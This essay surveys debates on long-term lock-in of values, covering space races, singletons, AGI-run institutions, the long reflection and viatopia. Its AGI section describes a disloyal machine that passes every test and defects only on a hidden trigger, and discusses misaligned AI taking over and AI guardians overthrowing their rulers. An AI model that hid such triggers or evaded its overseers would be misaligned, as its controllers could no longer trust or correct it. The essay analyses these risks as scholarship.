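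Patient enjoyers could in principle join this race and keep their plan for later. But the plan would give them no advantage at the frontier, so it would have to survive every round of copying without selection removing the variants that had lost it. In Hanson's model, settlers who fall behind keep the frontier's values and hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

*Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short journeys, which gives selection many generations to work. If ships flew directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

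Slower settlers might also be able to live on the trunks that the leaders left behind, and might do quite well if they were enjoyers. Hanson says that the most serious gap in his analysis may be that he neglects slower waves with different values. A wave that moved at 79% of the leaders' speed would reach about half the volume of space that they had reached, because volume depends on the cube of distance.

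A singleton could try to prevent the race by dividing up space in advance, but it would have to act early. Hanson (1998) explained in an online discussion that if settlers are already travelling at the highest sustainable speed, the resources needed to catch someone who gets ahead rise roughly exponentially with the lead. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the values of future settlers will depend on how strongly people coordinate "during a crucial era", a point on which he and Bostrom largely agree.

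Bostrom proposes to give every ship a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants. He would make the checks stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero. That chance would have to fall faster than the number of ships grew. If the number of ships doubled every generation while each ship's chance of rebelling halved, the total risk would stay the same in each generation, and a rebellion would eventually be almost certain. If each ship's chance fell by three-quarters instead, the total risk would halve every generation, and the singleton might avoid a rebellion forever. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone distant settlement until it had the means of control.

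### Rivals who want only to grow

In July 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the dispute in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He assumes that machines will eventually do almost all work better than people. Human values might still compete if the machines served them, just as a parent can hire a security guard to protect a child. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still have any disadvantage in that case.

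He separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is an arms race in which each side might prefer smaller arsenals, so both could gain from a treaty. The second is that some rivals might value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls their values "locust-like", although he came to regret the label. If burning a whole galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1% faster, a patient enjoyer would hesitate, because the galaxy is what she is saving for. A locust-like rival would burn it immediately and have no reason to sign a treaty forbidding this. Patience is least useful when competing well requires destroying the prize.

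Good values might also bring more ordinary handicaps. People who refuse to lie or exploit others cannot use every strategy, and those who care about biological humans must protect fragile bodies. Preventing value drift costs money, and careful reflection takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that countries that give digital beings legal protection could fall behind less scrupulous countries that do not.

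Much depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. One reader of Carlsmith's talk gave an 80% chance that defenders would, because everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach. On that estimate, leaving locust-like rivals alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The same reader admitted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith was surprised that anyone could be so confident about space warfare, and nobody has direct evidence about it.

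He is also not sure that the winners' world would lack consciousness, as it does in Bostrom's first scenario. Locust-like beings would have to be very intelligent to build spacecraft and fight rivals, and any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious. He still thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, and he concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on it, at least to restrain locust-like values, despite the dangers of imposing such limits.

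### Permanent tyranny and room for experiment

Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could reduce some risks but increase others. The main danger is that an oppressive regime becomes "global and permanent". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. That power would protect a tyrant from his subjects just as well as it would protect a good constitution from accumulators. Bostrom also expects better surveillance and lie detection, both of which a tyrant would want, to make a singleton easier to create.

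Carlsmith describes less dramatic failures, such as incompetence, uniformity and an end to discovery. He says a government that suppresses every possible successor would resemble Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A singleton might also decay without rivals, as Hanson fears, though its fall would at least end a tyranny.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could interfere very little in people's lives. It could allow experiments and step in only if one became dangerous. How much freedom this allows depends on how fast an experiment can spread. In the example, the accumulators need about 246 years to go from 1% of all wealth to 10%, so the singleton could watch them for generations before acting. But if they were uploads whose numbers doubled every week while everyone else's stayed the same, they would go from 1% of the population to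 10% in three and a half weeks. The singleton would then probably have to approve each copy in advance, which is much closer to the strict prevention that Bostrom rejected.

Political experiments would be harder to allow. Bostrom says a stable singleton must regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. If citizens could amend the constitution, accumulators might eventually gain enough influence to repeal the tax that kept them in check. But a ban on amendments would preserve any mistakes the founders made for as long as the singleton lasted.

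## Institutions run by artificial general intelligence

Bostrom's singleton would need officials who stay loyal to its constitution for thousands of years. Human officials have their own ambitions, and their successors may want something else. Machines might do better. The fullest case for this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023; first version 2022), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

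### Assumptions and steps

The argument assumes that engineers can build an AI system that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The system does not have to be much cleverer than people. Engineers might need more time to make AGI stable enough after inventing it, so the argument also assumes that somebody with large resources wants to pay for that work.

The argument then has three steps. First, an institution could store a detailed statement of its values without loss. Second, it could build AGI systems that competently carry out those values. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could prevent almost any disruption. Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AGI system's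 values might drift. They are most confident about an order that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and new technology entirely.

They claim only that all of this is possible, and do not predict that anyone will do it. But they give one general reason to take the prospect seriously. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that is very hard to leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of having done so is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.9% after 10,000. This arithmetic is usually used to argue that no order will last, but here it supports the view that one eventually will. The argument works only if some states really are that hard to leave, which the three steps are meant to establish.

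A locked-in order can still allow some change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, it could guarantee free elections forever without deciding who wins.

### Storing values without loss

Written constitutions preserve words better than intentions, and American judges still disagree about what the framers meant in 1787. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing minds, which might be digital copies of human brains or AI systems that understand a rule such as a ban on certain weapons. In a hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

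The stored minds would have to stay the same, although disks fail and stray errors creep into files. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent chance *p* of 1% of becoming corrupted between one check and the next. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

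With five copies, at least three must be corrupted:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001%

The table supposes that the institution checks its copies once a year and replaces the damaged ones.

| Number of copies | Chance of a corrupted majority in one year | Chance of avoiding this for a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | practically 0 |
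| 5 | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure about 30 times less likely. These figures slightly overstate the risk, because two randomly damaged copies would rarely give the same wrong answer. No past state could lower its yearly risk with so few resources.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that copies fail independently. If a tenth of the 1% yearly risk comes from something that corrupts every copy at once, such as a flaw in their shared software, the institution's yearly risk cannot fall below 0.1%. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 37%, whether it keeps five copies or five million.

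Storing copies far apart protects against many physical events that could damage several at once. Finnveden and colleagues add that events which damage many files together, such as an earthquake, are rare and easy to notice. Shared errors of judgement are harder to prevent. If the founders made a mistake in the original values, every copy contains it, and the voting system will preserve it. An argument that misleads one copy of a mind will probably mislead the others, because they think alike.

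### Keeping the machines loyal

Storing values perfectly does not help if the AI systems that act on them pursue other goals. The *alignment problem* is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling each other. They still suspected that enough time and effort could solve the problem, partly because engineers could design a machine without the competing desires most people have, such as for status or survival.

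Finnveden and colleagues think that a stable institution would only need to solve an easier version of the problem. Its machines would only have to be about as capable as people. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals and take as long as it liked to study the design of its own machines. The machines' values would not have to match their makers' exactly, because a ruling group might prefer a machine that mostly shares its aims to an endless series of human successors who each share them a little less.

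If alignment fails completely, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule instead of humans, which would be a post-human transition. Building AGI to make an order permanent could therefore end that order much sooner than leaving it to human officials would.

Even an AGI system that starts out loyal may change its goals as it learns. People's values seem to be spread across their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and they shift with age, hunger, company and argument. An AGI system's values might be spread out in the same way, so that learning a new job changed them. Keeping its goals in a separate module would protect them from new knowledge, but Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, sees good reasons to doubt that machines will store their values this way. He also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can in principle last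 forever, yet their values often change greatly, and software changes and degrades even though it does not die.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can be more stable than the minds that work for it. Suppose the institution wants a new kind of power station. It could copy a trusted AGI system, teach the copy only the engineering the job requires, and test whether this training has affected its loyalty. While the copy works, other copies that have spent much less time on the problem must approve each new design. Afterwards the institution resets the copy to its earlier state. For an important ruling, it could show several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and check whether they agree. Human institutions often last a long time even though their staff are far less loyal and can't be reset.

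A stored original would also partly answer Hanson's point that software rots through repeated changes. The original would stay unchanged, so the institution could return to it whenever later versions became too tangled. But it would fit the world less well each time, so somebody would have to adapt it again.

A disloyal machine could pass every test if it behaved well in all the situations that testers can create and badly only in one that they cannot. For instance, it could wait until somebody shows it the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. To catch such a machine, the institution would have to examine its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues mention an OpenAI team that came to understand a small part of a neural network in great detail, though people could not do this for every part of a large one. Finnveden and colleagues hope that many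 AGI systems working together could, but if all of those systems shared a hidden fault, their inspection might miss it.

The treatment of the machines is a separate difficulty. Constant resets and tests under stress would be cruel to a human mind and might be cruel to an artificial one, but an unscrupulous ruler would use them without settling the question. Finnveden and colleagues leave the ethical question open and suggest that engineers might design minds that such treatment does not harm.

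### Fixing values without freezing knowledge

An institution can fix its aims while letting other things change. For example, a ban on torture can survive the invention of the railway. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is not very likely to change a machine's values, and that philosophical argument is a greater danger. To prevent drift in values, an institution could allow open inquiry but check the results. Increasingly severe measures would be to keep its machines away from particular arguments that had caused trouble, to stop philosophy altogether, or to stop technological and social change as well.

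They describe three signs that new knowledge has corrupted a mind. The mind may contradict a value that the original stated plainly. A less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, may be confident that the better-informed mind has broken a rule that the copy never wanted broken. Or the mind's rulings may depend on something irrelevant, such as which argument came first.

Suppose a constitution requires an AGI system to protect human beings. Two centuries later, some people have copied their minds onto computers, and a few of these copies have merged. The founders never said whether a merged mind is one human being, two or none. A fresh copy of the original AGI judge would have the founders' values but would need someone to explain what a merged mind is, and choosing a word like "person" or "program" could affect its ruling. The institution could try many explanations and compare the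 rulings. If the rulings differed, it would have to make a choice that the original values did not determine.

The second sign also does not distinguish corruption from moral learning. If an institution had stored a well-meaning judge from 1700, he might have been certain, after reading a fair summary, that votes for women broke a rule he cared about. The institution would have had to decide in advance whether to trust him or his better-informed copies. Trusting the original would prevent both drift and correction, while trusting the copies would allow both.

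New knowledge probably does not have to change how an institution's values apply to familiar cases. But it will keep creating cases that those values do not settle, and each ruling on such a case adds to what the values mean. The founders might accept each of thousands of rulings and still dislike the combined result. An institution could avoid this entirely only by stopping the growth of knowledge, and it would then be lasting through stagnation. It might also lack the technology to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

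Finnveden and colleagues also concede that if everyone who reasons freely about ethics would eventually reach the same conclusions, institutions that allowed such reasoning would end up with the same values, whatever values they started with. Only institutions that refused to consider some questions could keep different values.

### What ended earlier orders

The third step is to protect the institution from all other threats. Finnveden and colleagues go through the main reasons governments have fallen or changed and ask whether each would still apply.

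Foreign intervention ended the supposed Thousand-Year Reich after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also unsettle a government by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. They also repeat the story that isolated Japan had almost completely suppressed guns before the American fleet arrived in 1853. Enomoto's evidence contradicts the claim about guns, though the fleet did help to bring down the shogunate. A world government would avoid both dangers because no foreign countries would remain, but this would require a political change that AGI does not bring about by itself.

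Ageing and death force every ruler to hand over power. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since many dictators lose power before old age, while regimes that survive for decades have to find new leaders. AGI systems would not age, and an assassin could not kill one that had copies in many places.

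Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of value change would end once people had invented every major technology. It might weaken earlier if AGI systems worked equally well for any goal, because a society could then adopt a new technology without adopting the values of the people who used it best.

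Internal rebellion succeeds largely because rulers depend on other people. If soldiers refuse to shoot and power workers strike, a government can fall within days. An institution whose machines did all the essential work could ignore a strike, so its opponents would have to attack it actively. In the extreme case, the institution could assign a loyal AGI system to watch each person.

Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at first. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using them around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year for each person watched, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If it fell tenfold each decade, watching one person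 would cost under $900 a year after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only have to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel.

They are least sure about computer security. A highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do only local damage in a more divided one. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, add that AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who use them. The machines that protected the government from its citizens would then be in the best position to overthrow it. The claim that AGI prevents rebellion therefore depends on AGI staying loyal.

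Natural disasters seem easier to handle. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity or permanently wrecks civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be about 37%. Machines might do considerably better, because they do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked sunlight for several years.

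### Whether anyone would become dominant

Goldstein and Salib object mainly to the third step, which supposes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They point out that no such institution has ever existed. In their view, lock-in depends mainly on whether one could emerge, which is more a political question than a technological one. Regular elections, divided government and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from becoming so powerful. If AGI appears in liberal democracies, they see no obvious way for a dominant institution to arise.

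Finnveden and colleagues suggest bargaining as one way these institutions could arise. Groups with different values could agree on a compromise, build AGI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and arm those systems so that nobody could break the agreement later. Goldstein and Salib reply that people already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind them with varying strength and for varying periods. They see no clear reason why anyone would prefer an agreement that is so strong and lasts so long.

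Rival states might have a reason to let AGI enforce their agreements, because no court can force them to keep their promises. In Assadi's example of two countries dividing disputed land, each would gain from a treaty that the other could not break, but they might want it to last 50 years instead of forever. MacAskill also expects countries to find some AGI-enforced treaties attractive, and adds that these need not last indefinitely. Bargaining therefore better explains why states might give machines this power than why they would make the agreements permanent.

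No dominant institution has arisen so far, but this is weak evidence that one is impossible because, as Finnveden and colleagues say, a world government has been technically feasible for only a short time. It is stronger evidence against assuming that one will arise, and anyone predicting lock-in needs to explain how that would happen.

MacAskill expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that even a small lead could become decisive. If one country is six months ahead of its rival and both double their capabilities every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong. If they double them every month, the leader is 64 times as strong. These ratios hold only if the rival stays six months behind, but it might steal the technology, receive it from allies or threaten war before the gap grew too wide.

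He adds that lock-in does not require a single ruler. One country could use AGI to entrench its own constitution and later come to dominate the world, or just keep its share of power. Several countries could entrench theirs at once if attackers had little chance against defenders. Tokugawa Japan illustrates the risk, since its order was secure at home until a foreign power acquired better ships. Each country would have to rely on defence staying easy, whatever was invented later.

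Competition between armed powers also troubled Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century may be the most important in history. He called lock-in a weak point of that argument. He thought advanced technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and much of the disorder that limits governments today, but he saw no similar reason to expect it to end attacks from outside. If such attacks continued, the most productive and aggressive beings might fill the galaxy. That future would also be predictable, but nobody would have chosen it. Goldstein and Salib criticise him for omitting political institutions from his list of factors.

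Hanson finds it easy to imagine immortal beings who keep competing, as scientists once thought bacteria did. He thinks only one of the scenarios MacAskill describes could plausibly produce a permanent ruler, the one in which a single AI system suddenly outgrows all others and takes over, and he doubts this will happen. He argues that even such a ruler would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so it could not rule forever. But a billion years would satisfy most people who want a lasting order, so this last point barely weakens the case.

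Hanson worries more that people will create the dominant power themselves. To prevent bad values from winning, they may give a central body the authority to limit competition, and that body could then lock in its own values. This is a serious objection to building such a body, but it also supports the view that lock-in is possible.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

In his essay, MacAskill responds to a broader doubt, that the effects of anything people do now will disappear over millions of years because history has always been in flux. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. He looks for *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have turned out differently but then last for much of the remaining life of civilisation. Such effects don't require a fixed regime. If either the United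 States or China came to dominate the world, its government might later become unrecognisable, but the distant future could still depend on which of them had won.

Death has always limited how long anyone's values stay in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But the copies would have shared Stalin's wish to be in charge and might have fought each other. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem with copies of human brains in general, because each copy would pursue its own happiness. They expect specially designed AGI systems to be more reliable.

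Rulers could also design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, and their makers would choose their preferences. A dictator would not have to watch subjects built to admire him. A free society could also stop moral change without meaning to, if every generation designed its children, human or artificial, to hold the morals of the day and nobody grew up to question them. Such a society might be very stable, but once most of its members were designed beings, it would have undergone a post-human transition.

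The people who start such a process would not have to plan for eternity. In MacAskill's example of "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are very likely to keep power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 95% chance of success, they have about a 42% chance of completing 17 stages, which add up to 1.3 million years. If they could secure only 10 years at a time, with the same 95% chance, their chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.6%. This strategy depends on each period of power making a longer one possible. That did not happen for the Tokugawa, whose hold on the domains was no firmer after 250 years.

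Finnveden and colleagues suggest why rulers might at least start building long-lasting institutions. If AGI brought a century's worth of wars and inventions within a few years, people in power would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once they had built them, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

The last way of making values permanent that MacAskill describes is self-modification, because people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and members of a political party could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. If such people were also immortal and powerful, their choices might shape the distant future.

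One reader replied that the same technology would make the future less stable, because it works like faster evolution. Some people would freeze their minds, but those who kept the ability to change would outcompete them. Many people also enjoy novelty and would rather keep exploring than settle on one set of values. A useful mutation in nature may take thousands of years to spread, but a mind that could rewrite itself might try a new motive every week, and others could copy whichever one brought the most wealth or power. Selection would then act much faster and on far more variety.

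The reply is persuasive as long as competition continues. A zealot who cannot learn from his mistakes will probably lose ground to a rival who can, unless he has fixed only his final aims and can still change his methods, as Christiano's patient altruists could. But more flexible rivals will not remove him if a dominant institution protects him or his star system is too hard to attack. Self-modification therefore makes an order more stable once competition has ended, but less stable before then. An institution that hoped to preserve its values would have to secure its position before the technology spread, or control who could use it.

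## The long reflection and viatopia

An institution that locks in its values before anyone can challenge them also locks in its mistakes. Two proposals try to avoid this by managing the future only temporarily. The *long reflection* is a pause in which humanity, having made itself safe, thinks about what is valuable before taking any irreversible step. *Viatopia*, a more general idea, is a society well placed to reach a very good future even though its members do not yet know what that future looks like.

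### Safety first, then thought

Toby Ord describes the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), which Hanson quotes at length in his Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it truly wants, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. Ord says that steps such as genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms should wait. The long reflection would therefore postpone a post-human transition without ruling one out.

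Ord suggests that the long reflection might take centuries or more. In a 2018 interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and he later mentioned a million years. His main reason for wanting this reflection is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today probably hold some beliefs that their descendants will find just as bad. If humanity settled the stars before reflecting, it might take those errors along.

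MacAskill thinks we would lose very little by delaying, because the Earth may have up to a billion years left and the stars will burn for far longer. Spending 10,000 of a billion years is like spending about seven hours of an 80-year life, and most people would gladly spend that long choosing a career. But unlike the person choosing a career, the people who finished the reflection would not be the ones who began it, because 10,000 years is more than 300 generations. That is long enough for a small group that grows slightly faster to become almost the whole population, as happened with early farming. The people who finished the reflection might hold whatever values had led their ancestors to have more children.

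In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes that the long reflection have many different cultures and fairly free migration, because people's choice of where to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He also suggests limiting the population of any one country, so that none can dominate the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that this limit conflicts with free migration. A popular country that reached its limit would have to turn migrants away, and migration would then no longer show where people wanted to live.

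Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different reason to think the prospect of a wise decision later is less reassuring than it seems for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. He thinks careful and open-minded people will probably avoid the worst futures anyway if they end up in control, and that most of the danger lies in futures where nobody gets the chance to reflect.

### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

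A long search for the right values is worthwhile only if a society could easily miss them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that it could. They compare every future with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, meaning that it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

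Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people who have ended war and restored nature. They list serious flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. The society might be far too small. It might treat digital minds as property, or give so many of them the vote that human values lost all influence. Its people might have constant pleasure but little friendship or knowledge, which matters a great deal on some theories of wellbeing and not at all on others. They conclude that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would accept.

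They suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors. If four factors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is only 0.1. If five factors are drawn at random between 0 and 1, their product averages about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of draws score at least half that.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, about 69% of the draws would reach half the score of the best in a thousand. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the product model with examples, such as a person whose life goes well in every respect except severe depression, but they do not claim to have proved it.

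Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine formal theories of value. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other theories cap the value that good things can add. On many of these theories, a vast civilisation could still lose most of its value if a tiny fraction of it went badly. They find only a few theories that are easier to satisfy, and think those have other serious problems.

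They accept the uncomfortable consequence that, if they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who hopes for a lasting human order would probably refuse that gamble. He could reasonably take this as a sign that his values are less demanding, in which case safety and decent government might be enough for him.

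Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe what happens if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. A society that did aim for it might succeed, even if the target is narrow. But they warn that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it turned meddling or paranoid and stifled the freedom it needed to learn.

### A way station instead of a destination

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes viatopia as a goal for the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He compares it to educating a teenager who has not chosen a career, or to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but there may be others.

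MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians aim for an ideal final state, but the ones they chose have usually appalled later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which MacAskill thinks would not be enough when many huge problems arrive together. For example, curing diseases sooner might be a reason to speed up AI, while the need for better coordination might be a reason to slow it down, and someone has to decide which matters more.

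MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It should also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win, and be hard to overturn. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. But the convention also protected slavery, so founders who fix only a process can still pass on their mistakes.

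In a reply to MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. A partial answer is that people with different goals often need the same things, and peace and scientific knowledge would help almost any society. This answer works less well for the rest of the list. Wei Dai, another reader, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thought that agreement might require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

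### A certain 45% and a gamble on 50%

MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib test this definition with an example in which a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society with an expected value of 50% of the physically possible maximum. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to produce a society worth 45% of that maximum.

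If a failed takeover leaves nothing of value, the takeover has an expected value of 20% × 50% = 10%, far less than 45%. Yet it is the only strategy with any chance of producing a formal viatopia, so someone maximising the chance of reaching viatopia would choose it and give up more than three-quarters of the expected value.

This is a good objection to using the 50% line as a target, but not to the idea of a way station. The definition specifies which societies count as viatopias, and doesn't imply that anyone should gamble on crossing the line. Moorhouse and MacAskill had already written that there is "nothing magical" about 50%, and that going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. By that standard, the certain 45% is clearly better than the gamble.

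In the example, Goldstein and Salib also measure value against the physical maximum, while MacAskill measures it against the best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth less than 90% of the physical maximum, the 45% society passes the test. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so under a moral view on which coups are wrong, a coup can lower the value of any outcome it leads to. He told Wiblin that he favours distributing power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and hear too little criticism to correct them.

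A more serious problem arises if the democratic society is worth only 5%, because the takeover's 10% is then higher in expected value even without a threshold. On the theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider most plausible, a pleasant society confined to one solar system might be worth far less than 5%. Their argument that the best futures are rare could therefore encourage ambitious people to gamble with a good society. The best protection is probably to doubt the 20%, since people who plan to seize power are poor judges of their own wisdom.

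### Growth during the wait

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a liberal society could hold a long reflection, because markets and democracy tend to produce growth, and growth brings radical change. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. People could spend those 200 years preparing for radical change only if they held it off in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development.

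| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 times today's | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 1.6 times | 7.3 times | 21,000 times |
| 3% | 4.4 times | 370 times | 7 trillion times |

One reply, based on the last column, is that growth at 3% would have to slow down within some centuries anyway, because an economy confined to the Earth could hardly grow 7 trillion times larger. A reflection that began after the slowdown would block much less growth. MacAskill's early description fits this order, since he placed the reflection at a time when humanity had far greater technological power than it has now.

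But the ban on settling other stars would then be one of the main limits on economic growth. People who were already very rich might not mind waiting, but a single group that broke the ban could claim more resources than anyone had ever owned, so the ban would still need reliable enforcement.

Defenders of the long reflection could also propose that growth continue during it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* recommends this because halting growth might make people worse at thinking. Businesses lose money when they misunderstand their customers, as armies lose wars when they misunderstand the world. Without such penalties, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or help one faction against another. In an economy that does not grow, people can get richer only at someone else's expense, so they may use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay's example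 is Tokugawa Japan, which it says made no great advance while it was closed to the world. This is weak evidence, because the Tokugawa never set out to improve moral understanding and Japan's economy still grew, though slowly.

The essay would also allow space settlement to continue, which gives up the pause's main protection, because settlers who left with bad values might soon be impossible to catch. A compromise would permit growth within the solar system and delay only the few irreversible steps. Viatopia is easier to reconcile with growth than a long pause is, since MacAskill includes abundance among the things viatopia needs.

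### Whether the pause would ever end

Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that such a compromise underestimates how much change is irreversible. Many small choices reinforce each other, and within a few decades their combined effect is extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding those cities now would be extremely expensive. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

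Ord hopes to avoid one, and guesses that the world could reach existential security with the bare minimum of binding international rules. He and Hanson disagree partly about what the pause has to stop. If it only has to stop steps such as launching ships to other galaxies, a few strict rules might be enough. If it also has to stop gradual changes in families, cities and beliefs, Hanson is surely right about how much control it would require. Ord wants to delay actions that could lock in "substantial aspects" of the future, which could mean either. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

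He also fears that a longer pause would become permanent. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going. If 100 groups must all agree and each is independently 99% likely to do so, the chance of unanimity is about 37%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 0.004%. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop. A pause that became permanent in this way might also be stagnant.

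The founders could let a simple majority end the pause, or set a date on which it expires. Either rule would weaken the veto, but would also make it easier for an impatient generation to end the pause too early. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a pause could have a yearly risk of collapse of at most about one in 95,000. For a 200-year pause, the limit would be about one in 1,900. A shorter pause would also give people less time to become attached to it. MacAskill now seems to lean towards a shorter pause. In a footnote to his 2026 essay, he calls it unwise to assume that a viatopia must last a long time, because superintelligence could make reflection much faster.

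### Reflection with the help of AI

In the most extreme version, which Goldstein and Salib discuss, a superintelligent AI system would do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. The economy would hardly change in that time, so their objection about growth would not apply. But people would then have to decide what to do with conclusions that might be very different from their own beliefs. They could force everyone to obey the system, which would be illiberal, or let it argue for its proposals in public without any special authority, in which case it might convince hardly anyone.

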